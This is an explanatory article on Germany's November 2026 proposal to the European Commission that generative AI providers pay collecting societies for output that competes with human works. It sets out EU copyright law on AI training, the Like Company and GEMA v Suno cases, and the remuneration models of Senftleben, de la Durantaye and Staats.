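# Collecting societies as the payment channel in Germany's November 2026 proposal on AI remuneration

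## What is a collecting society, and what does copyright law say about AI training?

A collecting society is an organisation that manages copyrights for many rights holders together. It collects money from the people and businesses that use protected works, deducts its costs, and passes the rest on to authors, performers, publishers, record labels and film producers. The term in EU law is "collective management organisation".

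In November 2026 the German government proposed to the European Commission that companies offering generative AI (systems that produce text, images, music or video on request) should pay, through collecting societies, for output that competes with human works. German authors and musicians have relied on such societies for decades. The proposal responds to a gap in EU copyright law, which on the prevailing reading allows AI companies to copy works from the internet to train their systems without paying.

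### Why collecting societies exist

A collecting society licenses the works of many rights holders together. A café that plays recorded music all day, for example, may get through a thousand songs in a week. Each song has a composer, usually a lyricist and often a publisher, any of whom could in principle forbid the café to play it. The owner cannot find and bargain with all of these people, and a composer cannot visit every café in the country to collect a few cents for one song on one afternoon. Instead, composers give the society the right to license their songs, it publishes a price list (a tariff), and the café pays one sum for the whole catalogue. The society then divides its income among those entitled to it under rules called a distribution plan.

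Small fees for playing recorded music in public add up to millions of euros a year. The *Geschäftsbericht 2025* (annual report) of GEMA, the society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, lists 185.3 million euros from this use. Writers are also paid for it, under what the trade calls the "pub right" (*Kneipenrecht*). VG Wort, the society for authors and publishers of texts, took in 10.39 million euros from this right, according to its *Geschäftsbericht 2025*. The basis is a 1967 framework agreement with an association of music organisers. The agreement fixes terms and rates for the association's members, and GEMA collects the money. Performers and record labels, who hold "related rights" in the recording rather than copyright in the song, have their own society, GVL. Its *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2026) puts its income from public performance at 51.4 million euros.

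The fourth of the large societies, for images and film, is the smallest. VG Bild-Kunst's *Geschäftsbericht 2024* reports 66.1 million euros for that year.

| Society | Whom it represents | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| GEMA | Composers, lyricists, music publishers | €1,337.7 million (2025) |
| GVL | Performers, record labels, music video producers, event organisers | €257.9 million (2025) |
| VG Wort | Authors and publishers of texts | €150.6 million (2025) |
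| VG Bild-Kunst | Visual artists, photographers, illustrators, designers, film-makers | €66.1 million (2024) |

The total is about 1.8 billion euros, though this probably counts some money twice, because GEMA's figure includes 169.8 million euros it collected for others under mandates. Music dominates either way, with GEMA's streaming income alone, 318.9 million euros, exceeding the combined income of VG Wort and VG Bild-Kunst.

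### The duties that come with the job

The Verwertungsgesellschaftengesetz (VGG) of 24 May 2016 governs German collecting societies. The federal law portal, Gesetze im Internet, provides an English version, the *Act on the Management of Copyright and Related Rights by Collecting Societies* (2016). *Neues Verwertungsgesellschaftengesetz*, a note by the law firm GÖRG, describes a double obligation to contract. Under section 9, a society must manage whichever rights a rights holder asks it to manage. Under section 34, it must license the rights it manages to anyone who asks, on reasonable terms.

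Both duties make sense for organisations that are close to monopolies in their fields. A novelist whom VG Wort turned away would have nowhere obvious to go, and a café without a GEMA licence could play very little. The second duty also weakens rights holders' bargaining position, because a society cannot refuse a licence to hold out for more money and can only argue about what is reasonable. During a dispute, the user can keep using the works if it pays the part of the price it accepts and either deposits the rest or pays it under reservation. This right is in section 37, and the Bundestag bill for the act carried it over from older law. An arbitration board at the German Patent and Trade Mark Office hears disputes over tariffs before they go to court.

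The same office supervises the societies, including how they share money among themselves. It is currently reviewing how a group of them divides the income from cable and similar retransmission of broadcasts. VG Wort reports that the group is holding back part of that income as a precaution.

### Exclusive rights and remuneration claims

The café needs a licence because composers have an exclusive right to permit or forbid the use, which also lets them set a price for it. The EU's 2001 copyright directive gives authors the same power over copying, through an "exclusive right to authorise or prohibit" reproduction.

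A remuneration claim is weaker because the law allows the use, and the rights holder cannot stop it but is entitled to payment in exchange. Germany's best-known example is the private-copying levy. Makers, importers and sellers of copying devices and storage media owe it because people may copy works for private use.

Collecting societies license works and collect payments under statutory claims, but the proportions vary widely. GEMA, the largest society, received 53.6 million euros from statutory claims in 2025, about 4 percent of its income, and earned most of the rest from licensing. At VG Wort, the writers' society, the levy on devices and storage media alone brought in 76.2 million euros across text, audio and video, roughly half of its income. A new claim against AI companies would therefore be a sideline for GEMA but an extension of VG Wort's existing work.

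German law allows only a collecting society to assert certain claims, an arrangement called mandatory collective management. Public library lending is an example. Once a publisher has sold a copy of a book, the author cannot stop a library from lending it, but section 27(2) of the German Copyright Act entitles the author to payment for the lending. Section 27(3) allows only a collecting society to claim that payment, so a novelist could not enforce an invoice sent to the library, even with complete records of every loan.

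Eight societies run a joint office for the lending royalty, which GVL lists among its shared bodies. The federal and state governments pay that office directly, so libraries do not have to deal with each society separately. In 2025 the governments paid 14.08 million euros, of which VG Wort received 9.12 million. The two sides have since negotiated higher payments from 2026, subject to the approval of the finance ministers. Authors cannot negotiate their own terms under this system, but few would have been able to anyway, because sums of this size are spread over so many books and loans.

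A statutory claim to payment can also go unpaid for years. Germany's 2021 act on upload platforms created payment claims against services such as YouTube. VG Wort pursues these claims with other societies under GEMA's lead, but they had yielded no money by the end of 2025, when proceedings were pending before the arbitration board and the courts.

### The exception for text and data mining

To train a generative AI system, developers usually copy works into a data set, format them, and process them again during training and testing (Verfassungsblog, 2025). They need permission for these copies unless an exception applies.

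In the EU, that exception is Article 4 of the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, which Germany enacted as section 44b of its Copyright Act, effective June 2021. It allows users, including commercial ones, to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining. The directive defines text and data mining broadly, as "any automated analytical technique" that examines digital text and data to produce information, such as patterns, trends and correlations.

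A rights holder can opt out by reserving the use. For works published online, the reservation has to be machine-readable, and lawyers have disagreed over what that means. Pukas, in *Künstliche Intelligenz und das Urheberrecht*, holds that a clear sentence in ordinary language is enough, and recommends stock phrases such as "text and data mining reserved", preferably in both English and German. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models also treats a reservation as effective if it is in a website's robots.txt file, which tells automated programs which pages they may visit. Only someone who holds exclusive rights in the work can make the reservation, so an author who has signed those rights over to a publisher may have to leave the decision to the publisher.

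Where nobody has opted out, the copying is free of charge. Hochschule Kaiserslautern's summary of the reform (2021) states this explicitly and gives artificial intelligence as an example of what is newly allowed. The reform also ended an earlier payment requirement. Since 2018, German law had allowed text and data mining for scientific research but required remuneration. VG Wort still recorded 0.44 million euros under text and data mining in 2024, presumably late payments for those earlier years, and nothing in 2025.

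Rights holders can therefore opt out, regain the power to forbid the use, and try to sell licences, alone or through a society. VG Bild-Kunst, for example, has added the right to train large language models to its contracts with creators, though the transfer takes effect only if the individual member agrees. Rights holders can also leave their works open, but then they receive nothing, because the current rules give them no statutory right to payment. Pukas proposed such a right in November 2025, modelled on the private-copying levy. Whoever collects training data would pay collecting societies a flat sum for works without an opt-out. He thought the German legislature could introduce this without waiting for the EU.

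### Does the exception cover generative AI?

Pukas reports that most German legal scholars now think the copyright exception for text and data mining covers AI training, at least in principle. Remarks by the Hamburg Regional Court in the first German case on AI training data support this view. According to the policy institute CEPA, Henna Virkkunen, an Executive Vice-President of the European Commission, has taken the same position, while the European Parliament has been exploring whether to make AI developers buy licences.

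Authors' groups question whether section 44b permits the training of generative AI. Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *Klärung und Anpassung 44b UrhG* (2024), an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, calls the provision a doubtful basis for such training and asks lawmakers to clarify it and attach a payment to it. One reason for doubt is that mining, as the law defines it, yields information about texts, whereas a generative system produces new texts, some of which compete with the old ones. But the definition covers "any" automated analysis and does not limit the type of information obtained. Learning statistical patterns from a million articles fits that wording well enough, whatever the developer does with the result.

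Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training as such is not reproduction in the legal sense, because a model encodes statistical patterns and does not fix the protected expression. On that view, a developer would hardly need an exception for the training itself. Bonadio relies on the Article 4 exception as a fallback, which applies wherever there is no effective opt-out.

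### Like Company v Google

Like Company v Google (C-250/25) is the first case on generative AI to come before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright academics, described it as a potential landmark. Like Company runs Hungarian web portals that are funded by advertising and have no paywall. In July 2023, one of them published an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, to summarise the article. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the answer described a pool, its exact measurements and critics' objections, none of which were in the original.

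Like Company sued under the press publishers' right, a related right that covers online use of press publications, and claims no copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the EU Court of Justice. Two concern whether training falls within the publisher's exclusive right to permit copying and whether the text and data mining exception allows it. The other two concern the chatbot's answers.

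On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, delivered his opinion. According to the Court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he recommended that the judges reject both training questions as hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He still gave his view that the exception, as a rule, permits the free use of protected works for training large language models.

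Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, is less favourable to AI companies than Bonadio on one point, because he accepts that training involves acts of reproduction. But he finds that the exception covers them. In his view, the "three-step test" does not call for a different reading. Under that test, exceptions must be confined to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of works and must not unreasonably harm rights holders. He cautions that some of his remarks on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

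Rijo sees a stronger case for publishers over the chatbot's answers. Anyone may repeat facts, but an answer may infringe copyright if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, or if the answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression to the point where the reader no longer needs the original. Rijo notes that the dolphin summary does not appear to meet that test.

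The opinion does not bind the judges, who are now deliberating. If they follow Szpunar on admissibility, they will not rule on training, and the question will stay open until another court refers it. If they do rule on it and agree with him, rights holders who have not opted out will have no claim to payment for training under existing law. His test for chatbot answers would help only where a chatbot reuses a particular press publication, so it would not help a writer or composer who loses work to output that copies no one in particular. Szpunar writes that intellectual property law can address only "a small fraction" of what AI will bring about.

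## What did the German government propose in November 2026?

In its reply to a European Commission consultation on copyright, the German government says it wants AI companies to pay, through collecting societies, for AI music that copies no particular song. Only rights holders who let AI companies train on their works free of charge would receive a share. Under Szpunar's test, a composer who loses commissions to such music would get nothing.

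The news agency dpa reported on the reply on 27 November 2026. The government had not published the document a day later, according to *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026). The public therefore knows its contents only from dpa and the outlets that retold dpa's report, mostly in paraphrase. Small differences in their wording leave some important points unclear.

### The justice minister's speech

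Federal Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig had outlined the idea on 9 November, at the annual copyright conference of the Initiative Urheberrecht in Berlin. The Initiative's member organisations represent about 140,000 authors and performers. *KI Newsletter #31* (2026), from the photographers' association FREELENS, likens the event to a national party conference for copyright.

Hubig said the payment should apply when AI generates content, "regardless of whether works are recognisable in the output", as Cornelißen quotes her. She argued that EU law governs generation in the EU wherever a company trained its model. She said a rule on training alone would be inadequate, citing the Munich Regional Court's judgment in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, in which, by her account, the court applied US law to the training that took place in the United States. Suno disagrees with the judgment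 and is considering an appeal.

Robert Staats, an executive board member of the collecting society VG Wort, had already sketched a right to payment for AI output at the same conference a year earlier. His version, too, applied whether or not anyone could still recognise the original work. Staats stressed that this was his personal opinion. Initiative Urheberrecht's *Neuer Wind im politischen Diskurs* (2025) lists Hubig as the most prominent speaker at that year's conference. Cornelißen considers her 2026 wording close to what the societies had suggested, but finds no proof that the government took the idea from them. He also points out that the societies would benefit, since they would administer a new and possibly large source of income and deduct their costs from it.

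### Who would pay, and for what

Providers of generative AI services would pay when their models generate content that competes with works made by people, according to tagesschau's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026). Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*, names Suno, Udio and Google's Lyria as examples from music. He describes the payment as a new remuneration claim that would give rights holders "a fair share of the value" that the use of AI systems in the EU creates.

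Suppose someone in Cologne asks a music generator for a cheerful song for a bakery's radio advertisement. The result resembles no existing song, so no composer can sue for infringement, but a local composer might otherwise have been paid to write it. Under the proposal, the company that runs the generator would owe a payment to a collecting society. The bakery and the person who typed the request would owe nothing, but Cornelißen expects providers to pass the charge on in their prices, so they might still bear part of the cost.

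The composer who lost this job would have no special claim to the money. Under the proposal, competition with human works determines when a provider must pay, but the money would be shared among rights holders who had allowed free training, whether or not the bakery would ever have hired them.

### Who would be paid

Collecting societies would distribute the money to rights holders. Cornelißen mentions GEMA and VG Wort as examples, but neither he nor Schwarzkopp reports that the government has chosen particular societies. Rights holders who refuse to allow training would get no share and would continue to negotiate licences with AI companies individually. Schwarzkopp points to Warner Music's agreement with Suno and Universal Music's with Udio, both of which also settled lawsuits. Warner and Universal are among the world's largest music companies, so their agreements are weak evidence of what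 a single songwriter could negotiate.

It is not clear what a rights holder must do to qualify. Cornelißen refers to people who release their works for training free of charge, while Schwarzkopp refers to people who make their works available for training. Under the current text and data mining exception, anyone who has not opted out already allows free training, usually without having thought about it. If not opting out is enough, the eligible group would include a very large number of people who have put text, pictures or music online, among them hobby bloggers who have never heard of VG Wort. If the government intends to require an express declaration, the group would be far smaller and the societies could keep a register of those who made one.

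The first reading fits current law better, since it requires no new consent. But it would make the collecting societies responsible for money belonging to people they have no contract with.

Either way, under the government's proposal a company could still train for free on works without an opt-out, and would owe money only once its system generated competing content. Pukas's flat payment differs because a company would owe it for gathering the works, even if it never released a product.

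### Proof of compliance and easier opt-outs

The reply also makes two demands about training. Companies that offer AI models in the EU would have to comply with EU copyright law wherever they trained the models, and they would have to prove that they comply. At present, a rights holder who sues over training must show that the developer used the work. Cornelißen notes that rights holders can usually show this only if the work is recognisable in the output.

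If the text and data mining exception covers AI training, a company would prove compliance largely by showing that it had lawful access to the works it copied and had left out works whose owners had opted out. dpa's report, as retold, does not specify what evidence would be enough. A written policy would be easy to produce but hard to check. A complete list of the works used would be much more informative, but it would be difficult to compile for a model trained on billions of web pages, and perhaps impossible to match to named authors.

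Schwarzkopp suspects that the demand comes too late, because Suno and similar tools are already widespread and courts have ruled on some of them. That is a fair point about models already trained, whose developers may not have kept the necessary records. It is less persuasive for future models, because a company that knew it would need to prove compliance could keep records from the start.

The government also wants to make it easier for rights holders to opt out of the use of their works and to check whether AI companies respect the opt-out. A clear rule on the form of an opt-out would settle the dispute over machine-readability, but authors would still need a way to find out whether a developer's software complied with their opt-outs.

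Under the German model, opt-outs would also determine who shares in the output payment, so the collecting societies would need reliable information about them. An author might opt out for one book but not another, or change her mind after a company has trained its model. A publisher holding exclusive rights might make the decision for her. These cases raise the questions of whose choice counts and from what date.

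### A separate review for press publishers

The government treats the news media separately. Some AI systems search the web for current reporting and summarise it in their answers. Readers satisfied with the summary have no need to visit the publisher's site, so publishers lose advertising and subscription income. According to Cornelißen, the government wants the EU to examine whether its copyright law has gaps here and whether publishers can enforce the press publishers' right, the related right at issue in Like Company v Google.

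This is a request for a review, and the reports contain no mention of a payment attached to it. It is also unclear from the reports whether a news summary would count as competing content under the general output payment, though it seems an obvious case because it can replace the article it summarises. If it counts, publishers who allow free training might receive money through a collecting society and also pursue AI companies under the publishers' own right. Lawmakers would have to decide whether one payment reduces the other.

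### The government's own warning

In its reply, the government also warns that new rules could make foundation models more expensive or restrict their availability. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which companies build chatbots and other products. Cornelißen and Schwarzkopp both report this as a warning about new rules in general, without connecting it specifically to the output payment.

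The two main duties would affect providers' costs differently. A charge on output would presumably rise with use, so a provider with few European customers would owe little. Providers would have to pay to prove compliance before signing up their first customer, which would be harder for a small developer than for Google. Providers could also respond by releasing a model later in the EU than elsewhere, or not at all. Neither Cornelißen nor Schwarzkopp estimates these effects, and nobody could do so seriously without a rate for the payment.

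### What the proposal leaves open

The reports describe who should pay whom, but almost none of the terms:

- The rate is missing, as is any indication of who would set it.
- So is the basis of calculation. Providers might pay a share of their revenue, a sum per user or a sum per generated item, and each would produce a very different bill.
- "Competing content" has no definition. Cornelißen thinks the term plausibly covers advertising copy and generated images, but finds it completely unclear for program code or a list of software test cases.
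- The territorial link is uncertain. Hubig spoke of content generated in the EU, whereas Schwarzkopp refers to the use of AI systems there. If a computer in Virginia writes a poem for a reader in Munich, the use takes place in the EU, but the generation arguably does not.
- The choice of society is open. A chatbot that writes texts, draws pictures and composes songs for one monthly fee touches the fields of several societies, in Germany alone.
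- The reports give no rule for dividing the money. Because the payment is due even when no work is recognisable, the output itself will often give no clue to whose work should earn a share.
- It is also unclear whether a provider that trained only on licensed works would have to pay. Its output competes with human works as much as anyone else's, but the provider has already paid for its training material.

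Some of these gaps are normal at this stage, because governments use consultation replies to tell the Commission what they would like it to consider, and the drafting comes later. The missing definition of competing content is more serious, because it determines whether the payment affects mainly music, image and text generators or almost every commercial use of generative AI.

### Where the proposal stands in the EU process

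The Commission had asked for views on how technology affects copyright and what to do about it. *Europäische Kommission*, on forschungsdaten.info, gives the deadline as 3 November 2026, the day Szpunar delivered his opinion. The consultation has closed, but the Commission has not yet presented a draft. According to Cornelißen, its work programme schedules a legislative package that also touches copyright for the second quarter of 2027. Nobody yet knows whether the package will include the German model.

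The European Parliament had already addressed the subject in a resolution of 10 March 2026. medianet's *Konferenz zu Urheberrecht und KI in Wien* (2026) lists a discussion of the resolution as the last item of a conference day on generative AI. A resolution cannot change the law by itself, since EU legislation normally starts with a Commission proposal.

On 20 November, at a meeting of EU culture and media ministers in Brussels, Germany and 14 other member states called on the Commission to propose legislation as soon as possible. Wolfram Weimer, the German government's commissioner for culture and media, led the initiative, and France, Poland, Spain, Austria and the Netherlands were among its supporters. According to Hesse (2026) in *KI und Urheberrecht*, the states want fair pay for rights holders whose content AI companies use, more transparency about training data and better enforcement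 of existing rights. They also want AI companies to keep lawful access to protected content.

Fifteen states are enough to meet one of the two conditions for a qualified majority in the Council, where national governments vote on EU laws. The states in favour must also represent 65 percent of the EU's population. But the appeal, as reported, concerned payment for the use of works and did not mention a charge on output. A government could support the appeal and still prefer compulsory licences for training, so the other 14 do not necessarily support the German model.

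The size of the coalition is also slightly uncertain. On 3 December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026), drawing on the news agency AFP, reported that on Germany's initiative, 13 countries had called for a revision of EU copyright rules to make AI companies pay creators. The report may refer to a second appeal or to a different count of the first.

Even with broad support, payments are probably years away. The Commission proposed the last major copyright directive in September 2016, the EU adopted it in April 2019, and member states had until June 2021 to write it into national law. A directive that followed the same timetable from spring 2027 would take effect in early 2032. A regulation would save some time because it applies without national legislation.

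### First reactions

Journalists were the first to comment on the output payment, including Schwarzkopp, who expressed doubts about enforcement, and Cornelißen, who remarked on prices and the societies' own interest. Representatives of rights holders had spoken a week earlier about the appeal of the 15 states. Schlinger (2026) reports in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* that GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, called the appeal a significant step against the "theft" of protected content by AI and thanked Weimer for his leadership. GESAC, the umbrella organisation of European collecting societies, called it "a strong signal". Weimer said that creative diversity must not be "a free raw material for the AI industry". Under the proposal that dpa reported a week later, works without an opt-out could still be used for training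 free of charge, and the payment would come afterwards, from the systems' output.

GEMA and the Initiative Urheberrecht had both asked for more than the government proposed in statements to the Bundestag. In its statement for the Bundestag hearing on 25 February 2026, GEMA (2026) called for rules on both training and the further use of AI output. The Initiative Urheberrecht wanted developers to get permission before training, with an output payment as a supplement. The government's model includes the output payment but would still require authors who object to training to opt out.

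## Why charge for output, and why only through collecting societies?

The case for charging AI companies for output rests on four claims. Companies often train their models outside the EU, where EU copyright law may not apply. Rights holders can seldom prove that a company used a particular work. The output that reduces their income usually resembles no single work, so it does not infringe copyright. And most rights holders are too small to negotiate with an AI company.

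Of these claims, only the one about lawful output calls for a charge on output. Lawmakers could deal with foreign training and missing proof by improving the rules on training. The weakness of small rights holders is an argument for collecting societies, whatever triggers the payment.

### Training abroad

GEMA's lawsuit against Suno is the best test yet of a German court's reach. Suno, an American company, trained its music generator in the United States on millions of complete recordings. The Munich Regional Court's judgment, LG München I (2026), records that Suno bypassed a technical barrier against downloading to copy songs from YouTube. GEMA sued over six works, including "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young".

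On 31 July 2026 the court ruled largely for GEMA. It forbade Suno to copy the songs in the United States for training, to store them inside its model in Germany, to make them available to the German public and to generate reworked versions of them. Each breach can cost Suno up to 250,000 euros. Suno must also disclose what it earned from four of the six works and pay damages for them. The law firm CMS notes that the judgment is not yet final, but GEMA can already enforce it if it puts up security.

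The court applied American law to the copying in the United States, as Hubig said in her speech. *KI-Flash* (2026), a summary by the law firm SKW Schwarz, adds that the court found no "fair use", the open-ended exception in American copyright law. So GEMA won on the foreign training as well, which weakens Hubig's argument somewhat. But according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, only collecting societies can bring a claim over American training before a German court, and only if the claim is linked to a German case. A novelist suing alone would probably have to go to the United States, where judges may interpret fair use more broadly.

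German law did apply to the model itself. Suno serves its German users from servers in Germany, and the court treated the songs stored in the model there as copies made in Germany. That reasoning covers only works the model has memorised, so it doesn't help the owner of a song that only contributed, along with millions of others, to the model's general statistics of pop music.

Senftleben (2026), a professor of intellectual property law in Amsterdam, considers output a firmer basis for payment than training in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative*. He points out that people can obtain output in every country where a company offers its system, wherever the training took place. He illustrates the difficulty with training by citing Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI in England, which raised the question of whether the disputed copying had happened there.

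The place of training would also matter much less if companies had to comply with EU copyright law wherever they trained, as the government proposes.

### Proving that a company used a work

The Munich court had already ruled against OpenAI in GEMA v OpenAI (November 2025), a case about song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. Staats, citing the judgment in *Gesetzliche Regelungsansätze bei KI-Nutzungen urheberrechtlich geschützter Werke*, writes that a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it, and that output that includes all or part of the work needs the rights holder's permission unless an exception applies. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI ruling is under appeal.

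Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes the Suno ruling as finding that the exception for text and data mining does not cover memorisation. A rights holder who can show that a model has memorised a work therefore has a good case, at least in Munich, even if the training was otherwise lawful.

Showing infringement takes some effort. GEMA's staff and lawyers typed each song's original lyrics into Suno, along with the title and a musical style such as "Schlager", a kind of German pop. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", but only four times for "Mambo No. 5". Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so the prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" should have produced 352 recordings. GEMA says that for each song it picked the recording that showed the infringement most plainly.

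This works for hits. An obscure song doesn't have dozens of cover versions, so it probably appears far less often in the training data, and a model is less likely to reproduce it. Its writer is also unlikely to have staff who can spend days typing in lyrics.

The Suno case is weaker evidence than it might seem that the use of works in training is hard to prove. According to Morrison Foerster, nobody disputed that the six songs were in Suno's training data. GEMA needed the recordings to show that the model had stored the songs, not to prove that Suno had used them.

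Lawmakers could also make proof easier. Deutscher Kulturrat's *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Kulturrates zum „Call for Evidence“ der EU-Kommission* (2026), from the umbrella organisation of Germany's cultural associations, recommends a rebuttable legal presumption that AI companies have used protected works. Staats wants lawmakers to consider similar relief. He observes that under Anthropic's copyright settlement in the United States, people can search a database to see whether the company used a given work for training, so AI companies can disclose which works they used.

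But a presumption would help authors only where training was unlawful. If the text and data mining exception allowed a company to use a work, proving that use entitles the author to nothing.

### Output that competes without copying

de la Durantaye (2026), in *Stellungnahme für das öffentliche Fachgespräch des Ausschusses für Kultur und Medien*, a statement to the Bundestag's culture committee, puts the central problem well. A law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, she divides the making of an AI product into stages. Most of the acts that copyright regulates take place during training, which does not directly threaten anyone's income. The threat comes when people use the finished product, and at that point there is often nothing for copyright to regulate. Most of the dangerous output imitates a style, and anyone may imitate a style.

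According to the Munich judgment, Suno subscribers pay 10 dollars a month for 500 songs, or 30 dollars for 2,000, and may use them commercially. No composer of radio jingles can compete with that price, which works out to two cents a song or less.

A generated song does not necessarily take a job from a composer. Suno had more than ten million users by May 2024, and most of them would presumably never have hired anyone. Neither de la Durantaye nor Senftleben estimates the lost income, so the size of the harm remains a matter of judgement.

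Another objection, this one of principle, is that copyright has never protected authors from competition as such. A young composer who grows up listening to GEMA's repertoire, learns from it and then undercuts older colleagues owes them nothing. Staats would answer that AI companies and their customers can earn this money only because protected works went into the training. Senftleben similarly argues that with every prompt, the system draws again on numerical values that the developer derived from human works. Both descriptions are accurate, but much the same is true of the young composer's memory. The better answer is probably scale, since no human competitor can supply the whole market at once for two cents a song.

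Senftleben also makes an argument that does not depend on fairness to individuals. Art and literature help societies reflect on themselves, and he doubts that AI systems, which recombine existing forms without experiencing anything, can do this. AI companies also need new human works, because models trained on the same old repertoire produce flatter output and miss new events and styles. This is a good reason to keep people writing and composing, but a weaker one to pay for existing works, because paying the heirs of a songwriter who died in 1980 would produce no new songs.

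### Too small to negotiate

An AI company that wants a licence will first go to a large publisher or record label, which can offer thousands of works in one contract. Negotiating with thousands of individual authors would cost more than most of their works are worth to the company. Senftleben sees a high risk of a winner-takes-all outcome. De la Durantaye confirms that smaller rights holders cannot yet earn considerable sums, whereas larger ones already can, especially from the small, specialised data sets that companies use to train particular applications.

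Authors with a large publisher are not necessarily safe either. Some have signed "buy-out" contracts, under which they received a single fee for all uses. If a contract promises a share of licence income, the publisher might call its agreement with the AI company a "data supply contract" and argue there is no licence income to share. German law gives authors a right to appropriate pay that overrides such terms, but Senftleben reports that many do not enforce it because they fear producers will blacklist them as difficult.

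These problems are a reason to pay authors through an organisation that acts for all of them, but they don't favour charging for output over charging for training, since Pukas's proposed payment for training data would also go through collecting societies.

### Senftleben: a basic payment that rights holders can give up

Senftleben bases his model on EU rules for recorded music. A radio station that broadcasts a commercially released recording must pay a single equitable remuneration for the performers and the record producer. Under his model, providers of generative AI, and possibly their users, would pay for the literary and artistic content that the systems generate, and only a collecting society could claim the money.

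Under the test he proposes, a provider pays for any text, picture or tune that copyright would protect if a person had made it. A jingle for a bakery would probably qualify, and a list of its opening hours would not. The test supplies a definition that the government's term "competing content" lacks, but nobody could apply it to every item, so someone would have to estimate how much of a service's output qualifies.

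Senftleben first published the idea in 2023. According to Staats, that version applied only where rights holders had not opted out, and it reserved the money for social and cultural purposes. In the 2026 article, collecting societies would distribute the money among authors and other rights holders.

According to the article, lawmakers who wanted to help rights holders as much as possible could require both individual licences and the output payment. Or they could drop the licence requirement, so that developers could train on everything and authors would receive only the output payment. This would help developers build better and more culturally varied models, but authors with moral objections to AI could no longer keep their works out of training.

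Senftleben suggests linking the two as a compromise. Every rights holder who belongs to a collecting society would receive a basic payment. Those who could get a better deal could file a declaration with their society to give up the payment and sell a licence instead. Those who reject AI altogether could make the same declaration and sell no licence, and developers could then no longer use their works.

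The compromise is weak when a publisher decides whether to license an author's works to an AI company, because licensed works drop out of the basic payment. An author with a buy-out contract could then lose the payment and get nothing from the licence. Senftleben hopes authors could at least use the basic payment to judge whether their share of a licence is fair, but he also says many would be afraid to act if it wasn't.

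### De la Durantaye: a charge on revenue

De la Durantaye would leave the rules on training largely as they are. Research projects that make their data sets freely available may already copy works without permission or payment, and she would extend this to the training of open foundation models. Companies that keep their data or models to themselves would still have to respect opt-outs and buy licences. She hopes this difference would encourage companies to support open projects.

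She would charge AI companies at the last stage, when people use the products. The amount would depend on a company's revenue from its services in the territory. Collecting societies would pay the money out to rights holders, taking into account what those rights holders had already received for licences.

Nobody would have to examine the output under this model. But the statement gives no rule for identifying which revenue comes from output that competes with human works. A company that sells a chatbot mainly to programmers might pay at the same rate as Suno. Free output would not increase the payment, although the ten songs a day that Suno gives away can also displace a composer's work.

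### Staats: payment on top of licensed training

Staats of VG Wort published a fuller version of his 2025 idea on 27 January 2026, again as his personal opinion. He thinks the text and data mining exception has little future. Rights holders gain nothing by leaving their works open, so he expects opting out to become the norm in most creative fields, which would leave the exception applying to very little. He proposes that lawmakers state that the exception does not cover AI training at all, so developers would need a licence for every protected work.

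For output he proposes a legal construction in three steps:

1. Authors receive a new exclusive right over AI output that a system has produced with the help of their works, even if nobody can recognise the works in it.
2. Since nobody could obtain permission from so many authors, the law at once allows everyone to use the output, provided that it keeps enough distance from any particular work and that the developer had licensed the training material.
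3. In return for this permission, authors and other rights holders receive a flat payment, which only a collecting society can claim.

The payment would be owed by the AI deployer, which is EU law's term for a person or organisation that uses an AI system other than for private purposes. In the bakery example, the bakery or its advertising agency would pay, not the company behind the music generator. No one would owe anything for a birthday song that a father generates for his daughter.

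As with the private-copying levy, no one would have to show that a particular work contributed to a particular output. Payment would require only that developers can be expected to use works of that kind for training. Staats argues that rights holders would not be paid twice, because the developer pays for training and the deployer pays for output.

His model would create far more payers than the other two. Collecting societies already deal with many small businesses, such as cafés and hairdressers, and VG Wort's general licence for companies already covers some internal uses of AI. A greater difficulty is that the permission depends on licensed training. If a developer had trained its system without the required licence, a bakery that used the system would infringe the new exclusive right, and the bakery cannot check whether the training was licensed.

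### Which model the government's design resembles

| Model | Who pays | What triggers payment | Relation to licences | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senftleben (compromise) | AI providers, possibly users | Output that copyright would protect if a person had made it | Rights holders can give up the payment to sell a licence or refuse training | Members of collecting societies who have not given it up |
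| de la Durantaye | AI companies | Revenue from AI services in the territory | Opt-outs and licences remain; societies take licence income into account | Rights holders |
| Staats | AI deployers, but not private users | Non-private use of output, if developers typically train on works of that kind | All training needs a licence; the payment comes on top | Rights holders whose kind of work developers typically use |
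| German government | AI providers | Generation of content that competes with human works | Those who refuse free training negotiate their own licences | Rights holders who allow free training |

The government's design is closest to Senftleben's compromise. Both would charge the provider and make rights holders choose between a share of the common payment and the freedom to license or refuse. The main difference in de la Durantaye's charge is that a licence would reduce a rights holder's share without necessarily ending it.

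Staats proposes payment for output only if the developer had licensed the training, whereas the government proposes it only for rights holders who had allowed training on their work for free. The government's payment would give rights holders a reason not to opt out, which would make Staats's prediction that everyone will opt out less likely to come true. Cornelißen thinks the government wants to make allowing free training attractive to small rights holders who will never negotiate with an AI company.

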